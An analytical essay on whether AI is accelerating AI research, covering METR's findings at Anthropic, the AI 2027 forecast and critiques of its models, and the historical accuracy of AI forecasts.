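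Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR (2026) used an eightfold increase in a worked example. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. It falls further if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or if people now ask for code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

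An older METR study, run between February and June 2025, instead found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer on tasks with AI tools than without them. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had sped them up, which is the best reason to distrust the Slack polls. The study isn't good evidence about today's tools, which are far more capable.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the developers who gain most from AI, which would make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI probably helped developers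 more in early 2026 than a year before, but that their data were only "very weak evidence" of how much more.

### Could something else explain the acceleration?

Tadepalli's main alternative explanation is faster growth in the computing power researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but did not publicly do so for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more chips, since they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli therefore thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew faster than before. Doubling that computing power relative to the old trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

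Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, then tried to divide the credit. In Greenblatt's model, where L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments,

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Suppose that AI multiplies labour by four and Anthropic responds by giving its researchers four times as much computing power. The extra labour alone would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, and the extra computing power alone would make it 1.9 times as fast, for a combined speedup of four times. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speedup, measured in logarithms because the effects multiply. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share attributes about 44% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

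Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic added as much computing power as it should have, without data on how much it actually added. Chips are scarce, and a company that wants more for experiments may have to take them from training or from paying customers. If Anthropic added less computing power than Tadepalli assumes, the calculation understates AI's contribution.

The right division also depends on the purpose. If Anthropic moved chips to its researchers only because AI had made them more productive, then AI indirectly caused the acceleration from those extra chips too, and METR's 80% could still be correct. But only the labour part is relevant to an explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli concludes from the smaller share that regulators who want to slow AI research should limit the computing power available for it.

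After METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist proposed another cause in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar amount only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to help from coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. So nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-time gain from training models to reason, arriving a year later.

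In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI also found that AI capability had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. METR accepted that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. It thought AI had since become the main cause, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. If Anthropic's rate climbs well past double during 2027, it will be hard to attribute the acceleration to a one-time gain from reasoning.

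Part of the acceleration may also come from how progress is measured. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. METR added that models now score close to full marks on many of these benchmarks, so the latest scores are less informative.

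### Can AI judge research as well as do it?

Researchers also have to judge which ideas deserve an experiment. METR's 20 November update on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

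One of the new tasks asked models to design AI tests for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Developers can't easily train a model to choose a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

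AI's weak judgement is consistent with METR's main finding, because people at Anthropic still choose the research directions. They can test far more ideas if AI writes the code and runs the experiments. But as AI speeds up everything else, choosing directions will take up a growing share of the remaining work, and AI would have to get better at it before it could replace the researchers. Also, METR tested publicly available models, and Anthropic may have better ones.

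### Who changed their minds

Cotra called METR's findings the most important news about AI risk "in the last couple of years". She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project now forecasts superhuman AI researchers in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) concluded that recursive self-improvement was much nearer than people had believed and called for an emergency stop.

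Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, changed his view only slightly because he had already expected something similar. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he was more surprised that METR's own staff had not expected it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

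Nearly all of these people took an intelligence explosion seriously before November, so we can't infer from their reactions how AI researchers in general read METR's findings. Paul Christiano's warning about loss of control dates from September, so METR's report can't have caused it.

Tadepalli moved in the opposite direction, first publishing an explanation that largely supported METR and then, on 22 November, arguing that people were "updating too quickly". One reason was that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will go on to match top experts in every field. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will reach that level by the end of 2027. The models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks give Tadepalli's objection some support.

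Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which many people, including Tadepalli, had thought was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. Google's Gemini 4 models then did extremely well on benchmarks. If AI assistance now decided which company makes the fastest progress, a company with weaker assistants should not have been able to catch up. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

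Andrew O'Shei, a software developer who teaches in Paris, makes the familiar argument in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) that faster programming will move the bottleneck to experiments, which need chips, electricity and clean data. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw none that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further in the next year, which counts against his argument in the short term. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these bottlenecks, so O'Shei and other sceptics can't examine the evidence most relevant to their objection.

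## How did the AI 2027 forecast stand up to review and to events?

Outsiders have examined *AI 2027* in unusual detail because its authors published the models and code behind it. Critics found serious faults in the model that produced its dates. The authors estimate that AI has nevertheless advanced at roughly 65–75% of the predicted pace. In 2025 they moved their dates later, but in 2026 they moved them earlier, and by November 2026 they again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

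### How the authors built the forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They supported its dates with two quantitative models, one for the timeline and one for the takeoff.

The timeline model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per research engineer using 5% of the company's computing power.

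In their simpler method, Lifland and Jurkovic projected the trend in METR's time horizons forward. In March 2025, the leading model succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 15 minutes. They estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months, then calculated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set the required length at 1.5 months of human work and Lifland at 10 years. They ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing most inputs from wide ranges, to get a spread of dates.

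Lifland gave more weight to a method called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score. It then adds time for everything that makes real work harder than the test, such as very large codebases and vague instructions. For example, Lifland allowed six months for AI to learn to work without automatic feedback, but thought it could take from 0.8 to 45 months.

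The forecasters then adjusted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The table shows their April 2025 median forecasts for the year a superhuman coder would arrive, along with those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
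| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than any of the final medians.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts at that point. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divides by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up their progress. It estimates that humans would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With a multiplier of 5, this would take about ten months, or less if the multiplier rose along the way.

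### A growth curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who uses the pseudonym titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined only the timeline model and objected mainly to the shape of one curve.

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that time horizons would grow "superexponentially". In the model, this meant that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

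T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n increases, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total approaches 10T but never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings finish within 50 months. Lifland and Jurkovic's median was 4.5 months, which puts the limit at 45 months, around the end of 2028.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months needed if doubling time is constant | Months needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
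|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 131 years of work | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 137 million years of work | 180 | 44.3 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 45 |

As titotal acknowledged, a curve like this can still be a useful approximation over a short period. The simple model of AI research also reaches infinity when r is above 1, and nobody takes that part literally. The more serious problem is that when a curve has a fixed end date, the evidence has almost no effect on the forecast. In the last column of the table, raising the requirement from 1.5 months of work to 131 years, about a thousandfold, delays the superhuman coder by only ten months.

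A Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035, about eight years later than in the original, because more than half of the simulations used other curves. The criticism therefore severely undermines the superexponential curve but only partly applies to the whole forecast. Lifland replied that anyone who assumed a much lower starting point should also give the superexponential curve a lower probability.

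Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for including the curve. They thought going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. METR had also found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months for 2019–2025. titotal doubted the first reason, arguing that an amateur can do a week's programming by following tutorials but a year-long project takes experience, and that AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The recent acceleration is evidence of faster growth, but it fits many curves.

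titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of only a few months. This is a more serious problem for the forecast than the infinity itself, because if the data fit both curves about as well, the forecasters must have chosen theirs by judgement.

The model also fitted the past poorly. It assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and titotal ran this part of the model backwards. This implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. Once titotal included the modelled speedup, the median superexponential curve did not match METR's historical data at all.

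For Benchmarks and gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation did not use it and relied instead on each forecaster's guess about when AI would match the best people. Lifland said the curve had informed the guesses, but Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve's entire 80% range.

Finally, titotal showed that a graph the authors had shared widely came from neither method. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, not 10%, and the graph left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lifland compared the graph with real runs of the model and agreed that it was unrepresentative.

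### What the authors defended and what they changed

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, after comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. Most importantly, he better accounted for the growing difficulty of improving software. He also stopped fixing the acceleration at 10% per doubling. His median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the benchmarks-and-gaps method. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

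Lifland agreed to correct parts of the write-up but defended publishing an imperfect model, since it let readers see where the dates came from and gave critics something to improve. This is a good defence of publishing the code, because titotal could not have found comparable errors in a chief executive's remark that AGI is two years away. It is a weaker defence of the presentation, because thousands of simulations can make a guess look like a measurement. In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

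In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He has a point, because a curve that departs from the old trend doesn't by itself refute people who expect the trend to change. But that doesn't excuse a model whose account of 2022 contradicts what its own author believes.

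The forecasters later found a bug in this part of the code. They had meant the research multiplier's excess above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. In their example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have made research 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error changed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. It also explains the strange results titotal found for the past, because the faulty formula lets the multiplier fall below 1 when run backward, which the intended formula never does.

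### How 2025 compared with the story

The scenario's early predictions could soon be checked against events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review from the end of September 2025, found that the predictions for mid-2025 had come true about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for all of 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if events kept up with the story and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, leading companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation only around October, after about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

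| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | About October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results. They found that progress was at 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on the method, and summarised this as roughly 65%. In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data gave a figure closer to 75%.

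The authors graded their own forecast. They decided which sentences counted as predictions and how to group them, and they had to estimate some of the outcomes, such as the size of the largest training run. But they published a spreadsheet of all the numerical predictions. They also decided against counting every prediction equally, which would have given a more flattering mean of 75% and median of 84%, because they thought it a worse measure.

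The graph that titotal had criticised also affected the grading. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph. Anyone who relied on the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule on the authors' favourite measure.

An average also hides large differences between predictions. How much AI speeds up AI research matters far more to an intelligence explosion than a company's valuation, and at the end of 2025 the authors put that speedup at only about 17% of what they had predicted. By then they had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the story.

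Many of the story's descriptions held up better. AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to get people to use them, while specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT agent booking a trip when it released the product in July 2025, but had similar trouble getting people to use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September.

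The percentage can also be turned into dates for the takeoff, which in the story runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the 65% estimate to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. These calculations assume that a takeoff would lag behind the story by the same proportion as revenue and test scores, and there is no strong reason to think it would.

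### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replaced the timeline and takeoff models with a single new one. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The bug had affected this same assumption.

The new model forecasts an "Automated Coder". This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows the authors' medians for this milestone, which is not quite the same as a superhuman coder.

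| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the shift in April came from new measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited METR's results for newer models and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

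By August the authors agreed with much of titotal's criticism of time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend is. The authors therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

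They preferred uplift, and the simplest version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the excess of this multiplier above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

This avoids the infinity, but the inputs are still uncertain. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months, as the authors inferred from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

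### The update of November 2026

Within three months, METR's findings at Anthropic had changed the authors' minds again. In November, Lifland and colleagues took the findings to mean that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

The update mainly forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027. The 35–65% chance they give to AI matching top experts by the end of 2027 is for a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work.

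Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters want a slowdown, and if one happens, a later date would not prove their forecasts wrong.

The change was large. Kokotajlo had previously given an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In August, Lifland's median for automating coding alone was January 2030, but by November he expected AI to replace all the researchers by the end of 2027.

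The authors used several methods to forecast the SAR.

| Method | Forecast for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit from each point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
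| Extending Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods use data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's acceleration was partly a one-time gain, several of the methods would be wrong for the same reason. The February date needs particular caution because the authors got it by discarding every simulation that did not match METR's findings. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, more than 96% of simulations had not predicted such a large speed-up. The authors tried to work out why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They also wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though probably none that would overturn the main result.

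Mowshowitz thought they were right to move their dates earlier but had gone somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

On one measure, events were ahead of the story. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the authors reconstructed the story's trends and found that AI's help would not make progress 1.7 times as fast until around April 2027. If METR is right, that happened five months early. In August, they had estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the story. Both findings could be true, because the August estimate averaged many predictions and the November one concerned AI's effect on research. But the November figure depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration.

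### The untested takeoff

Events have so far tested only the part of AI 2027 before the takeoff. AI agents, revenue and time horizons developed broadly as AI 2027 predicted, though often later, and AI now seems to be speeding up AI research. None of this shows how quickly a superhuman coder would lead to superintelligence. In February 2026, AI 2027 authors Kokotajlo and Lifland gave median estimates of about one year and about two years, respectively, for that step.

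Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, criticised this part of the forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. To make research 100 times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 99% of it. The large multipliers late in the takeoff therefore require AI to remove almost every bottleneck.

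AI 2027 estimated its multipliers with some bottlenecks in mind, so Amdahl's law doesn't refute them. But it also assumed that companies could use better algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AI. An August 2026 update to the model included the training needed to put software improvements into practice, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The November update kept the takeoff model's basic assumption that automated research will speed itself up. The first milestone that could begin to test that assumption is the superhuman coder, due in the story in March 2027.

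## How accurate have earlier forecasts about AI been?

Twentieth-century forecasters often expected human-level AI far too soon. Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated near-term progress, especially in mathematics. The same person could make both mistakes, underestimating AI's test scores next year while expecting AGI decades too early. Nobody has yet been able to check the accuracy of a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

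### The record up to 2012

Three early forecasts about AI were too optimistic. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would pass for human with about 30% of the people who questioned it. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who gave AI its name, thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

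The Dartmouth prediction is one of five famous AI predictions that Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. A few selected predictions can make a field look worse than it is, so a larger collection is better evidence. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had already analysed such a collection in *How We're Predicting AI*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

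The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, made by 21 of the 62 experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%), was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. One cynical explanation is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the researcher wrong in time to matter. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

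They found no evidence in the data that experts predicted any better than non-experts. However, they could not measure the accuracy of most predictions, because the predicted dates had not arrived. Only 15 had already failed, and the evidence against the rest was mainly that they followed a pattern similar to that of the failed ones. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2026–2035, and could still be right.

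AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that all six predictions made before 1980 expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. This supports the view that early forecasters were unusually optimistic, though six is a small sample. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered predictions in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. People with a surprising prediction have more reason to publish it, so popular forecasts may well give earlier dates than the profession as a whole would.

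Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasts of human-level AI were poor partly because of the nature of the task. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever received that kind of feedback about human-level AI.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasters get feedback when they predict how AI will score on a test. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts for several tests, including MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The forecasters he commissioned predicted a best score of 12.7% by the middle of 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, mostly because of one new model, Minerva.

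Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that he had slightly overestimated the score on MATH and slightly underestimated the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was a little more accurate than his, and neither repeated the previous year's large miss.

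The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters. By September 2025, it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four questions about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

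| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% accuracy on the MATH dataset. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) records a best score of 94.8% by the end of 2024.

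The participants underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated how much carbon dioxide devices would be capturing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. This may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

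Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Someone forecasting AI progress therefore needs a good reason to depart from a trend, though choosing the right trend can be difficult.

LEAP's experts also clearly underestimated progress on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). Their median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each one solved adds almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

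In spring 2026 the panel's experts forecast that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute reported that the best AI had almost reached that figure before the survey closed.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest known miss concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to need another 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem of this kind, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They expected it to need 22 years just to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal.

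AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers a similar question in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054, as Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof passed several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The AI Impacts respondents' forecast was therefore more than twenty years too late.

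Some of the survey forecasts were closer. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2023 respondents gave several milestones, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model, at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. Coding agents were already doing related work by 2025.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

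In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent new concepts. Starting from past frequency is usually good practice, but here it described human mathematicians, and the question was about a new kind of problem-solver. Many panelists with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI solved it 20 months later.

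LEAP's official results may understate how far off the panel was. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Someone therefore had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 for it to count by the end of 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains that he noticed this and gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030.

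The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no", and the panelists who gave the lowest probabilities will score best, even though AI had helped to solve two of the problems by November 2026. The median expert's 10% is hard to justify under the Clay rules, so many panelists were probably forecasting whether a problem would be solved, rather than whether the prize would be awarded. The 2030 question, to which the median expert gave only 20%, is a fairer test because a solution published by the end of 2028 could still count.

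### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and his rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

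He had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could grade himself on some of the same questions.

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro by end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success by end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
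| Work tasks done with AI by end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". But his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Even *AI 2027*, which he considers one of the most accurate forecasts overall, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

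Todd mostly scored questions that he had answered himself, and most of them concern test scores, mathematics or AI companies' revenue, areas in which AI has advanced especially fast. The misses also share a cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so everyone who did this was wrong on several questions at once. Five misses with a shared cause are weaker evidence of poor judgement than five unrelated misses would be.

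He also notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point. If his scorecard had included more questions about the wider economy, it would have shown less underestimation.

A survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, gives a more balanced picture. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

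| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
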